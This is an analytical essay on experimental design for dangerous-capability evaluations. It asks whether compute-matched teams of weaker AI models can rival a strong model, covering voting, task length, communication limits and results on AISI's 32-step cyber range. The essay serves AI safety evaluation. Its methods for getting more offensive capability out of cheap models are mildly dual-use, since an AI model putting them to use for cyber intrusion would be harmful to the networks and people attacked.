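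The team scored higher on one benchmark, tied on one and scored lower on three. Most of the gaps were tiny, at three questions on GPQA, two on MuSiQue and five on HLE. The team's lead on AIME was six questions out of 60, which could easily be luck. When the sub-agents also wrote out their reasoning, the team's score rose to 24.8% on GAIA and 15.0% on MuSiQue. Without written reasoning on either side, the team scored clearly lower on GAIA (12.7% to 20.6%), AIME (20.0% to 28.3%) and GPQA (42.4% to 47.0%), but higher on MuSiQue and HLE.

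The AIME result is also poor evidence for dividing labour. In the winning configuration, the planner stopped calling its sub-agents on AIME, so one 8B model did the work. It had a structured memory that summarised earlier steps, which the 32B model lacked. When Żywot and colleagues removed the memory, the AIME score dropped to 36.7%, below that of a single 8B model with tools. GPQA was similar, with only five tool calls over the whole benchmark. On GAIA and MuSiQue, the two benchmarks where the team of models depended most on its tools, it beat a single 8B model by about one percentage point. A fairer test would have given the 32B model the same memory.

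The team averaged 8.5 seconds per question, compared with 34.3 seconds for the 32B model on the same hardware, and used at most about 11,700 tokens per question. If the 32B model used about 19,500, as the single 8B model with tools did, it performed nearly seven times as many operations as the team. Under PACE's rule, the team's AIME result therefore counts as a gain over this particular baseline, subject to the doubts about luck and memory. The three losses are inconclusive under the rule because the team used less compute. It might have caught up on GPQA if it had used the remaining compute for several runs and a vote, which the study didn't try.

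The 32B model was only four times the size of the 8B model, and on AIME the 8B model with tools started just five points behind it. The gap in strength would have to be much larger to resemble the one between freely downloadable models and the best closed model.

### Four arms and whole curves

An experiment comparing weak and strong models needs four arms: one weak model, several independent attempts by the weak model, a team of weak models that communicate, and one strong model. Żywot and colleagues did not include the independent attempts, so their results can't separate the value of teamwork from that of trying several times. Most of the studies that used copies of one model did not test a stronger model.

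Each arm should run at several budgets, because a single budget can be misleading. In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) plotted performance against budget on 216 programming contest problems. Independent attempts solved more problems than an agent that could run and debug its code at every cost up to $2 per problem, and also when the budget was measured in model calls. Dong and Shigida caution that agents have clear advantages on software projects, where the model has to navigate many files.

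They also derive a way to compare methods that differ in both strength and price. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the best method to repeat under a large fixed budget is the one with the highest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c.

Suppose the strong model, which succeeds 70% of the time, costs $1 per attempt. Its score is then 1.20. The weak model, which succeeds 10% of the time, scores 2.11 if its attempts cost 5 cents each, so a dollar is better spent on twenty weak attempts. If the weak model succeeded only 2% of the time, it would score 0.40, and twenty attempts would produce a success only 33% of the time. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that each one is checked perfectly. Contest problems come close to meeting the second condition because an automatic judge marks every answer.

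The invented results below show how curves could change the conclusion of the billing experiment. The components have 5 billion active parameters and the strong model has 200 billion. Within each column, all four arms use the same number of operations.

| Arm | 5 million weak tokens (125,000 strong) | 20 million (500,000) | 80 million (2 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weak model, one long run | 3% | 4% | 4% |
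| Independent weak attempts | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| Communicating weak models | 2% | 20% | 45% |
| One strong model | 30% | 55% | 60% |

The difference between the second and third rows measures what communication adds, and the difference between the third and fourth measures how far the team is from replacing the strong model. Communication seems to hurt at the smallest budget, because the team spends its tokens on coordination before making any progress, but at the largest budget it adds 35 percentage points over independent attempts. The team is still improving at the largest budget, so an experimenter who stopped at 20 million tokens would have badly underestimated the team.

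For a fair comparison, the independent attempts need the same tests and selection method as the team. The strong model should also be allowed to restart or sample several answers, since Dong and Shigida found that stopping an agent and starting again could be more cost-efficient than letting it continue. Both sides also need comparable tuning. In a PACE simulation where teams had no real advantage, trying 20 designs without counting the resources spent on the search falsely showed success 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% under a stricter procedure.

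In the formal claim about danger, the budget B should be whatever resources an attacker could plausibly have, which may not match the compute the strong model uses. A team of weak models that costs ten times as much as a strong model is a poor substitute for a customer who can buy either, but it could still be a serious threat if used by an attacker who can't get the strong model. The budget is naturally measured in operations and elapsed time for someone who runs downloaded models on rented hardware, and in dollars for someone who buys access.

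### Whether training compute belongs in the account

Training takes so much compute that including it would decide almost any comparison. A common approximation is 6 operations per active parameter for each training token. If both models learned from 10 trillion tokens, training took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations for the 200-billion-parameter model and 3 × 10²³ for the 5-billion-parameter model. The larger figure is enough compute to run the 200-billion-parameter model 30 million times at a million tokens per run. If the difference in training compute were counted in a single experiment, the team of weak models could use practically unlimited compute for its runs.

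Training compute can be left out when assessing an attacker who downloads a finished model, because that attacker doesn't have to train it. It matters for a group that would have to train its own model, since the smaller one takes only a fortieth as much computation to train, and for a government that wants to know how much training a dangerous system required. Even then, the figure for the small model may be too low, because it leaves out the training of any larger model whose outputs the small one learned from.

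The comparison should count training done specifically for the experiment, because it can reduce the compute needed to run the models. When He and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter team a second time on its own successful work, its budget fell from 9.6 to 6.4 independent agents with no loss of accuracy. Counting only the compute used for running would miss the compute used for that second round of training. Experimenters should report the compute used for running, for tuning and extra training, and for the original training as three separate figures, and allow the strong model the same amount of tuning and extra training as the team.

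## Measuring performance against component strength and task length

The invented curves for the billing experiment compared one weak model with one strong model on tasks of a single length. They can't show whether a team with slightly better components would have matched the strong model, or whether the original team would have failed on a task twice as long. To find out, experimenters have to test every combination of several component strengths and task lengths.

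The results form a grid in which each cell gives the success rates of a single model and a team of copies of that model, both with the same declared budget. In the invented grid below, task length is the time a skilled person would need, and each team has ten members.

| Component strength | 1-hour tasks (one model / ten) | 4-hour tasks (one / ten) | 16-hour tasks (one / ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% / 73% | 27% / 50% | 12% / 27% |
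| Medium | 73% / 88% | 50% / 73% | 27% / 50% |
| Strong | 88% / 95% | 73% / 88% | 50% / 73% |

Here ten weak models do as well as one medium model at every task length, and ten medium models do as well as one strong model. More models make up for less strength at a steady rate, so an attacker who can't get the medium model can run ten copies of the weak one instead.

If combining models helped only above a minimum component strength, the weak row would read 50% / 50%, 27% / 27% and 12% / 12%, and even a hundred weak models would not raise the scores, while the other rows would still show gains. If the gap between ten weak models and one medium model widened with task length, the ten might match the medium model on one-hour tasks but score 40% against its 50% on four-hour tasks and 12% against its 27% on sixteen-hour tasks.

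If more computing can smoothly make up for weaker models, a dangerous task gradually comes within their reach as computing gets cheaper. If the task requires a minimum model strength, cheaper computing won't be enough and better models will be needed. If the gap widens with task length, short proxy tasks make teams look more dangerous than they are.

Experimenters should measure component strength on tasks outside the grid, so that a lucky score in the grid doesn't also make a model look strong. The members of a team should be equally strong, because a team with a strong planner and weak executors has no single value on the strength axis.

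### Compounding error and voting

Compounding errors could produce all three patterns. If each step succeeds with probability p = 95%, the chance of finishing a task of n = 32 steps without a failure is pⁿ, or 19%.

Now let three components attempt every step, and let the software act on the majority answer. The majority is right if all three are right, with probability p³, or if exactly two are, with probability 3p²(1 − p). The total is

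3p² − 2p³.

When p is 95%, voting triples the number of calls and raises the success rate of each step to 99.3%. The success rate for the whole task rises to 79%, four times what it is without voting.

Voting helps reliable components much more than unreliable ones. A single model that is right 95% of the time at each step has an even chance of getting through about 13 steps, and voting extends this to about 95. For a model that is right 70% of the time, voting extends it only from 1.9 steps to 2.8. For a model that is right 40% of the time, voting lowers the success rate per step to 35% if there is only one wrong answer to choose, because the majority is then usually wrong. Voting can therefore widen the gap between strong and weak components, and create a minimum strength below which it doesn't help, even if weak models have no special difficulty working together.

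The 79% figure holds only if the software can check the steps by comparing answers. On many real steps, three different commands might all be reasonable, and three written plans will almost never match word for word. If the software has to pick an answer at random, the success rate for the whole task falls back to 19%. If it had a perfect test of each answer, the rate would be 99.6%.

The calculation also assumes independent errors. If each component is still right 95% of the time but all three fail together on 1% of steps, the success rate for the whole task falls from 79% to 62%. If the components share half of their errors, it falls to 42%, and if they share all of them, voting is no better than using a single component.

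Finally, it assumes that somebody has already worked out the steps. If the team has to do this itself and finds a workable plan 60% of the time, the overall success rate drops to about 48%, and voting on the steps can't raise it above 60%.

### Whether the risk of failure stays constant

To use these formulas on real tasks, experimenters would need to know how many steps each one has, and usually nobody does. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a version that needs only the time a skilled human would take. Suppose an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of human work, which statisticians call a constant hazard. If T is the length of task that it completes half the time, its success rate on a task of length t is

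2^(−t/T).

T works like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of its one-day tasks completes a quarter of its two-day tasks. The agent should complete 80% of tasks that are about a third as long as T, and 99% of tasks that are about a seventieth as long.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data on software and research tasks about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. He stressed that the result was only suggestive and might not hold for other tasks. The curve predicts that a model's 50% horizon will be three times its 80% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, and METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives a ratio of four to six across models. Human success also falls more slowly than the curve predicts. People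 completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, from which the curve predicts a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%.

A ratio above three suggests that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord had accepted this by February 2026, writing that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate".

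Zhao argues that the curve can't show this either, because it mixes tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of eight. The average success rate is 55% on two-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would predict 30% on four-hour tasks. The true average is 38%, because the easier tasks account for more and more of the successes. The risk seems to fall with length, although it is constant within every task. (Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote.)

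Repeated runs can help to separate the explanations. If the hazard is constant within each task, succeeding twice on a task of length t is as likely as succeeding once on tasks of length 2t, even when some tasks are much harder than others. The length at which one success is as likely as two at length t is more than 2t if the hazard falls during a task, and less than 2t if it rises. Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older release, the results for each of the five strongest models pointed to a rising hazard.

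That finding is fragile. In the newer release, it disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The test also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that difficulty per minute of human work doesn't change with task length. Even a clear result could mean either that agents get worse as they go or that longer tasks are harder per minute.

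Evaluators should build each task in the grid in several lengths, so that the four-hour version contains the one-hour version, and run every version several times. Using unrelated short and long tasks would confuse the effect of length with the effect of difficulty.

### Long tasks with the plan supplied

Two experiments from 2025 varied length in this controlled way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied all the knowledge and the whole plan, so any failure had to come from carrying out the plan.

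All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without an error. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones in the same family. Most of these models would have scored about the same on a one-step test but very differently on a fifty-step test. A component can therefore look strong enough on the subtasks and still be much weaker on a long task.

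Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, partly because of the models' own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer errors, and models made more new errors when it contained more. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. The reasoning models also carried out far more steps in a single turn, with GPT-5 completing more than 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

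The researchers also found that combining several outputs from a smaller model did not reproduce the benefit of a larger one. This is evidence against the idea that using more copies of a model can steadily make up for its weakness, at least when each copy has to do the whole task.

Meyerson and colleagues ran a million-move Towers of Hanoi task with MAKER, a system in which each component handles only one step. MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Each call received the current position, the previous move and the strategy, and returned the next move and the new position. The calls did not include the rest of the history, so old mistakes couldn't accumulate in the model's context.

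If an answer needs a lead of k votes and, in the worst case, the right answer competes with a single wrong one, the probability of finishing s steps without error is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)^(−s).

The required lead grows with the logarithm of s, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step. The lead depends far more on p. The table applies the formula to the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, with a 95% target success rate for the whole run.

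| Success rate per step | Lead needed (k) | Average answers per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 95% | 6 | 7 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 51% | 421 | about 21,000 |

If each component is right only 50% of the time, no number of votes is enough. Above 50%, more votes can make up for weaker components, but the number needed is small for good components and quickly becomes impractical for poor ones. If the wrong answers are scattered among many possibilities, the minimum accuracy is lower than 50%, because the right answer only has to be the most common one.

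The steps have to be small for majority voting to work. By a rough calculation, if a component that gets each move right 95% of the time had to return 100 moves at once, fewer than 1% of its answers would be entirely correct, and a vote would almost never include the two correct answers needed for a majority.

MAKER needed a lead of three votes. The errors were not fully independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long or badly formatted answers were more likely to be wrong, so the system discarded them and asked again. Discarding these answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two answers were both wrong.

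Both experiments gave the models the plan. Sinha and colleagues named the word to look up in every turn, and Meyerson and colleagues put a complete strategy for the puzzle in every prompt. MAKER is therefore strong evidence that weak components can carry out an enormous number of known steps, but it did not test whether they could find those steps themselves. Meyerson and colleagues also distinguish execution from insight. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with a version in which models also vote on how to split the problem, but multiplication also has a well-known decomposition.

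### Teams of weaker and stronger models

Kim and colleagues ran the largest study of model strength on more realistic tasks. Their 260 configurations vary the model (nine from three companies), the setup (a single agent or one of four kinds of team) and the benchmark (six in total). The benchmarks cover web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. The single agent and the teams had matched budgets, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial.

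On average, teams scored 0.3% lower than a single agent, but the effect varied widely by task. Teams with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher in financial analysis, where agents can study company filings, news and operations separately. Teams of independent agents scored 70.0% lower in the planning game, where each action depends on the one before. Teams there used their budget to discuss actions that a single agent could simply take.

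Using a team tended to stop helping once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. This is an upper limit, so it leaves room for gains where components are weak. The 45% figure is very uncertain because it is the ratio of two fitted coefficients, and the one for the number of agents could easily be zero. There are also exceptions on both sides of the limit. Teams that debated among themselves gained 5.6% on office work, where single agents averaged 63%, while coordinated teams lost 19% on command-line tasks, where single agents averaged only 34%. The main result that holds up under the researchers' strictest statistical check is that teams score higher on tasks where single agents also score higher, which is not evidence of an upper limit.

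Kim and colleagues also estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused. They put this "error amplification" at 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator, compared with 1 for a single agent. The rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3, so independent teams did not fail 17 times as often. The software joined the independent agents' answers together without a vote, so the result isn't evidence against voting.

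Kim and colleagues' statistical model has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in scores among configurations left out of the fit. A much simpler model, with only the strength of the AI model, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The full model correctly predicted the best arrangement of agents for 87% of the configurations left out, which makes it more useful for choosing a kind of team than for predicting how well the team will do. They acknowledge that predicting scores on a new benchmark remains difficult.

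*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, July 2026) is a smaller study that looks more like a search for a minimum component strength. Teams of one, three, five and seven agents attempted 89 command-line tasks. The agents had roles such as exploring, solving and testing, and each passed a summary to the next.

| Agents | GPT-5-nano: success | GPT-5-nano: solved tasks that every run solved | GPT-5-mini: success | GPT-5-mini: solved tasks that every run solved |
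|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% | 11% | 29.6% | 42% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 11% | 34.1% | 46% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 5% | 34.8% | 36% |
| 7 | 10.5% | 5% | 31.5% | 46% |

GPT-5-nano, the weakest model, did no better in teams than alone. No team of GPT-5-nano agents came close to matching a single GPT-5-mini agent, while a five-agent team of the much stronger GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.5%. Sander and colleagues conclude that architecture can improve a capable model's performance but can't substitute for a capable model. Larger teams were also no more consistent. At every team size, each model succeeded on every run for fewer than half of the tasks it solved at least once.

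Larger teams used more tokens, so a small budget is unlikely to explain the flat results for nano. But teams of seven often ran out of time. With mini, an average of 50 attempts per run timed out, compared with about 3 for the single agent, which probably explains much of the drop beyond five agents. Mini's gain is also smaller when partial success counts, since the share of individual tests passed rose only from 51% to 54%.

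This is good evidence of a minimum strength for one kind of team on one benchmark. It doesn't show what the minimum is, because only two weak models were tested at all four sizes. Since every agent worked from earlier agents' summaries, an early misunderstanding could also spread through the team. A team that voted on small steps might have done better.

### The Last Ones as the result to beat

For cyber offence, AISI's 32-step corporate network range, The Last Ones, already provides a useful part of the grid. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI reports partial progress as well as completion, plotting the average number of steps completed against tokens used, with one curve for each model.

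Models complete more steps when they are stronger and when they have a larger token budget. With 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and the first version of Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. That version was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so none of these figures is an upper limit.

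If each step had the same chance of success and a failure ended the attempt, a system would need about 96.3% reliability per step to finish all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It would complete 18 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22, and with only ten runs, that difference is small enough that compounding error alone could explain its results. But the calculation assumes that all the steps are equally hard, which is unlikely.

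AISI tested single agents, so the curves don't directly show whether a team could do the same, but they provide a baseline for judging one. Suppose ten copies of Opus 4.6 each had 10 million tokens. Together they would use 100 million tokens, so the fair comparison is with one copy given 100 million. The team would have to beat that copy's 16 steps to show a benefit from teamwork, not the 9.8 steps that one copy averaged with 10 million tokens. It would have to reach 22 steps to match the first Mythos Preview. The test would also have to use the same undefended network, where the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

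Systems can also rank differently by average number of steps completed than by number of completed attacks. A team that reliably reaches step 20 and then stops has a higher average than one that completes the attack half the time and otherwise fails at step 5, but only the second threatens the whole network. Experimenters should report both measures.

### Fitting the grid

With enough cells filled in, experimenters can estimate the exchange rate between numbers and strength. A reasonable starting point is

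ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + bS − c log₂L + g log₂N,

where P is the success rate, S is component strength, L is task length and N is the number of components. The left-hand side, called the log-odds, keeps predictions between 0 and 100%. One more unit of strength is worth b/g doublings of the team. In the invented grid at the start, one level of strength raises the log-odds by 1 and each doubling of the team raises them by 0.3, so moving up a level is worth about 3.3 doublings, or ten times as many components.

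This equation assumes a smooth exchange, so experimenters should compare it with versions that don't. If g shrinks as L grows, teams lose their advantage on longer tasks. If g is zero below some strength τ and positive above it, τ is the minimum component strength at which teams have an advantage. Experimenters should also fit a version in which g rises gradually with strength, because a gradual rise can look like a threshold when only a few models are tested.

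To test for a threshold, experimenters can simulate many grids from the gradual version, fit both versions to each, and count how often the threshold version fits better by at least as much as it does on the real data. Standard significance tests aren't reliable here, because τ has no meaning if there is no threshold. The experiment needs several strength levels on each side of the suspected minimum, and at least three team sizes at each level. It also needs long enough tasks, which rules out RangeBench, whose attack chains all have three steps.

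Small samples and compounding errors can each create a false threshold. If a cell has no successes in 20 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, so a team could be twice as good as its components without the experiment detecting it. Shorter versions of the task, on which weak models sometimes succeed, can reveal such a gain. Compounding errors can make steady progress look sudden. As reliability per step rises from 90% to 95% to 98%, success on 32 steps rises from 3% to 19% to 52%. Recording how many steps each run completes helps distinguish a steep curve from a real threshold.

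Any fitted curve becomes unreliable outside the tested range. If an agent completes half of its one-hour tasks, a constant hazard predicts 0.4% success on eight-hour tasks, while a typical curve of the kind METR uses predicts about 16%. Both could fit the data up to two hours. AISI has a related problem with its longest tasks. Only six of its separate cyber tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the results can't show at what length it would start to fail.

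Extrapolating across a threshold is worse, because the relationship changes there. If teams of strong and medium models benefit steadily from extra members, that is no reason to expect the same of models below τ. Finding that extra members don't help very weak models is also weak evidence about the next generation of cheap models, which may be above τ. Experimenters can check how well their equation extrapolates by fitting it without the weakest models or the longest tasks, then predicting the missing cells. Leaving out random cells is a much easier test, because the remaining cells surround the missing ones.

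## Restricting communication and context between components

When a team of weak models fails on a long task, the components may be unable to do the steps, or each may lack facts that another has. To test this, experimenters can limit the messages between components and how much of the task each one receives. If the team does almost as well under these limits, the task splits into nearly separate parts. If its success rate falls sharply, the task probably requires information to be combined in one place, although the components may just be bad at writing short messages.

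Suppose an experimenter randomly divides a billing program's 2,000 files equally among ten components that can't exchange messages. If a fault is visible only by comparing two particular files, the same component will hold both about 10% of the time, so even perfect components would find only about a tenth of such faults. Faults visible in a single file would be no harder to find than if the files had not been divided.

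Experimenters need to vary four things separately: the size of messages, the number of rounds, which components can communicate with each other, and how much of the task each one sees. Ten rounds of 100-token messages contain as much text as one round of 1,000-token messages, but only the ten rounds let a component send a query and use the reply. The pattern of connections between components can matter too. *AgentsNet* (2025) tests agents on five distributed-computing problems across different network structures.

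A team of models can sometimes get around a limit placed on each member. In an experiment by He and colleagues, each member could read one message or transfer that allowance to another member. When the members were copies of a 27-billion-parameter model, some collected enough allowances to read every fact, and accuracy rose by 18 percentage points. To test whether a team can succeed without any member seeing the whole task, an experimenter therefore has to cap how many allowances one member can collect.

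### People working from partial views

Ought, a non-profit, studied "factored cognition", the idea that people can do complex thinking by dividing it into small, self-contained pieces. From September to November 2018, it ran a relay in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles that require some code, taken from the website Project Euler (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020, *Solving Math Problems by Relay*). Each person worked for ten minutes, then passed notes and code to somebody who had not seen the earlier work. They solved four of the 40 problems they started.

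A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relays averaged 72 minutes per problem, but the time was unevenly spread, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. The rules limited each player to ten minutes but did not limit the notes. One player recalled ten-page documents that took the whole ten minutes to read. That player made the most progress when the notes named a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest chain, one wrong line of code was still there when the work reached the last of 41 players.

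Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone, and stress that they made no rigorous comparison. Ought (2018) added that some participants could not have solved the problems alone either, so it was hard to blame the failures on dividing the work. The experiment needed a control in which the same programmers worked alone for the same total time.

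Ought also had small groups answer reading-comprehension questions by splitting them into subquestions, usually with 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that took one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours. The time limit made people frantic, and Ought concluded that it should limit the amount of text instead, for example to 400 characters in and out of each piece. Ought thought that its participants could learn to answer such questions reliably, but that the experiments had probably not yet reached the hard part of factored cognition.

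*What we do and why* (2019) explains Ought's switch that year from dividing tasks to dividing the checking of answers. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide which of two experts was honest about a music review that both had read in full. The judge could ask up to six questions, and a new judge assessed the answers to each one in the same way. Ought said it had not yet shown that this worked reliably. One question went through 195 assignments and 22 people over more than two months without reaching an answer.

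*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested a simpler version on film reviews. Experts wrote a true or false claim about each review and supported it with subclaims and short quotations. Other experts added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and the system accepted a claim only if every step looked valid. On 49 reviews, the system classified 69% of the claims correctly, while judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. However, Ought described the method as brittle, and it chose the scoring rule after seeing the data. Another rule classified 55% correctly.

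Some of the errors show what is lost when components see only part of a text. For example, quotations calling a film's characters "kids" and "brats" seemed to support the false claim that the film featured high-school activists. Elsewhere the review made clear that the characters were older, but that evidence was too scattered to fit into a 200-character quotation. People can understand a film review, so errors like this one come from the restriction, not from weak components.

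### What messages can add

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a mathematical argument about when communication can help. Let Y be the right answer, S the evidence that every agent sees, X₁ to X_K the evidence that only one agent sees, and M all the messages. I(A; B | C) is the amount of information, in bits, that B adds about A for someone who already knows C. The result is:

if I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S) = 0, then I(Y; M | S) = 0.

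If the agents' private evidence adds nothing about the answer beyond the shared evidence, their messages add nothing either. The agents write the messages using only the evidence and random choices, and processing evidence cannot create new information about the answer.

Messages can still save computation. Suppose every agent sees the same very large number and has to find its factors. The number already determines its factors, so a message that states them adds no information in this sense, but it saves the reader an enormous amount of work. A team can therefore benefit from sharing calculations even when all agents see the same evidence, but experiments are needed to determine whether it beats independent attempts with the same budget. The argument also leaves out feedback from outside, such as the result of running a test on a repaired billing program, which provides new evidence.

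Evidence split among agents may be useless until someone combines all of it. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's example, three agents each hold a random bit, and the answer is the exclusive-or of the three, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise. Someone who knows only two of the bits still has a 50% chance of guessing the answer. An experimenter who let the agents share evidence only in pairs would therefore wrongly conclude that sharing was pointless.

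However, a task can depend on all the evidence and still need very little communication. The first agent can send its bit to the second, which then sends the third one bit indicating whether the total so far is odd. The third can then compute the answer. These two one-bit messages are enough if the agents can determine what to send.

Agents that exchange opinions instead of facts can lose all the information they need to answer a question. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. Each correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, so they learn nothing by sharing these estimates, but they can answer the question if they share the connector types. On 60 similar problems, combining the agents' probabilities by the best available formula gave 44 right answers,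 and sharing the facts gave 60. Votes and confidence scores are therefore a poor test of whether a task needs communication.

### Split evidence and placebo messages

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran an experiment in which communication should have helped. Five copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to choose among four candidates. Each copy saw all four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate, but only two of the six that favoured the right one.

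| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Debate with real messages | 18.2% |
| Debate with placebo messages | 24.8% |
| Vote among 30 independent answers from partial views | 1.0% |
| Guessing at random | 25.0% |

The debate did far better than the vote while using about as many tokens, but the experiment gives no reason to credit the content of the messages. In the placebo condition, the software replaced each message with one about a different problem, cut or repeated to the same number of characters, and the agents did slightly better than in the real debate.

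The low scores help to explain this. The shared evidence pointed to the wrong candidate, so agents working alone scored far below chance, and anything that led them to change their answers could raise the score towards 25%. The real debate mostly confirmed the shared mistake. In exploratory records, when all five agents favoured the wrong candidate, an agent changed its mind only 4.4% of the time after real messages, compared with 63% after placebo messages. All the agents mentioned all their private criteria in only 6% of problems.

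The placebo was an imperfect match because it used 48% more tokens and the same four candidate names appeared in every problem. The experiment also used only one model, whereas He and colleagues found that models of three different sizes did well when they forwarded their private facts. The result shows why a team has to outperform chance and a placebo as well as independent components, but we can infer little from it about whether other components could share evidence.

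### Tasks that require communication

For some tasks, researchers can prove how much agents have to communicate. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra et al., 2025) divides a long input equally among agents and studies three kinds of task, using an idealised version of the architecture behind language models.

| Task | Example | Communication needed | Does adding agents save time? |
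|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Find one entry in a long list | The same small amount for any number of agents | No, since one agent is already fast |
| State tracking | Decide whether a long string of bits has an odd number of ones | Grows with the number of agents | Yes |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Find the boss of George's friend from scattered facts | Grows with the number of links | Not in the worst case |

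State tracking is the exclusive-or example with more bits. With N bits, w agents need roughly N/w + log₂w sequential steps. Ignoring constant factors, one agent needs about 1,024 steps for 1,024 bits, while 32 agents need about 32 + 5 = 37. Voting is no substitute for dividing the string among agents, because if each agent sees the whole string but can reason only briefly, the number of voters required grows faster than any power of the string's length.

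Multi-hop reasoning probably resembles the dangerous tasks more closely. In the billing program, tracing a refund through five functions, each held by a different component, takes several rounds of messages because each reply determines which function to check next. A two-round limit would prevent the components from finishing the trace unless the messages were large enough to give one component most of the code.

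These proofs assume that the agents follow the best possible plan. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested Llama models, the researchers wrote the communication rules themselves, and the results broadly matched the theory. The proofs and experiments therefore show how much communication a task needs when it is decomposed well, but not whether weak models would find a good decomposition.

Message size and number of rounds can partly replace each other. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent holds a table of yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry they need. If the table has 1,024 entries and the first agent must send its message without knowing which one is needed, the message must be on the order of 1,024 bits long to convey the answer reliably. If the second agent asks first, 10 bits for the question and 1 for the reply are enough.

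Models often do worse than the theory allows. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) divided the data for 30 programming problems among teams of 2 to 100 agents. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of three open models, succeeded 62% of the time on tasks where one agent could collect everyone's partial result, such as finding the largest number. On tasks like sorting, where any agent's data could affect any part of the answer, it succeeded 12% of the time, and never with 50 or more agents. With GPT-OSS-120B, even teams of two had a success rate 15% to 49% lower than that of one agent with all the data.

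Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents gathered enough information but couldn't combine it. They base this on partial scores being much higher than success rates. On the simplest tasks, for example, DeepSeek had a partial score of 88% and a success rate of 62%. But the partial score on those tasks counts answers close to the right one, so it doesn't directly measure what information each agent had received. The benchmark is also stricter than most real work, because every agent must give the complete answer, while a team repairing a billing program needs to submit only one repair.

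The best channel varied with the model. DeepSeek did better with messages to everyone (40%) than with shared files (32%), while GPT-OSS-120B did better with messages to chosen recipients (20%) than with messages to everyone (14%). An experimenter who tries only one channel may attribute a poor result to the task when the channel doesn't suit the model.

### A dose-response experiment

A dose-response experiment measures the effects of different amounts of something. Here the dose is the total number of tokens each component may send during the run, set at 0, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. In the billing experiment, each of the ten components has access to 200 of the 2,000 files, and the team may submit one repair. The rule for choosing that repair must stay the same at every dose and must not give the components another way to exchange information.

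The experimenters should also count the tokens delivered, because a 100-token message to nine other components gives the team 900 tokens to read. At the highest dose, the team receives up to 900,000 tokens if each recipient reads each message once. That is under 5% of its 20-million-token budget, so the doses change the information available to the components much more than the computing they have left.

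The design needs two controls. In the shuffled-message control, each component receives messages with the same number of tokens and at the same point in the run, but taken from the team's work on a different billing program. In the full-context control, every component can open all the files and read the others' notes. The invented results below show three possible patterns. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for real messages and the second for shuffled ones.

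| Tokens each component may send | Nearly separate parts | A few facts to exchange | Information held together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 6% | 5% |
| 100 | 50% / 48% | 38% / 6% | 5% / 5% |
| 1,000 | 51% / 47% | 47% / 7% | 8% / 6% |
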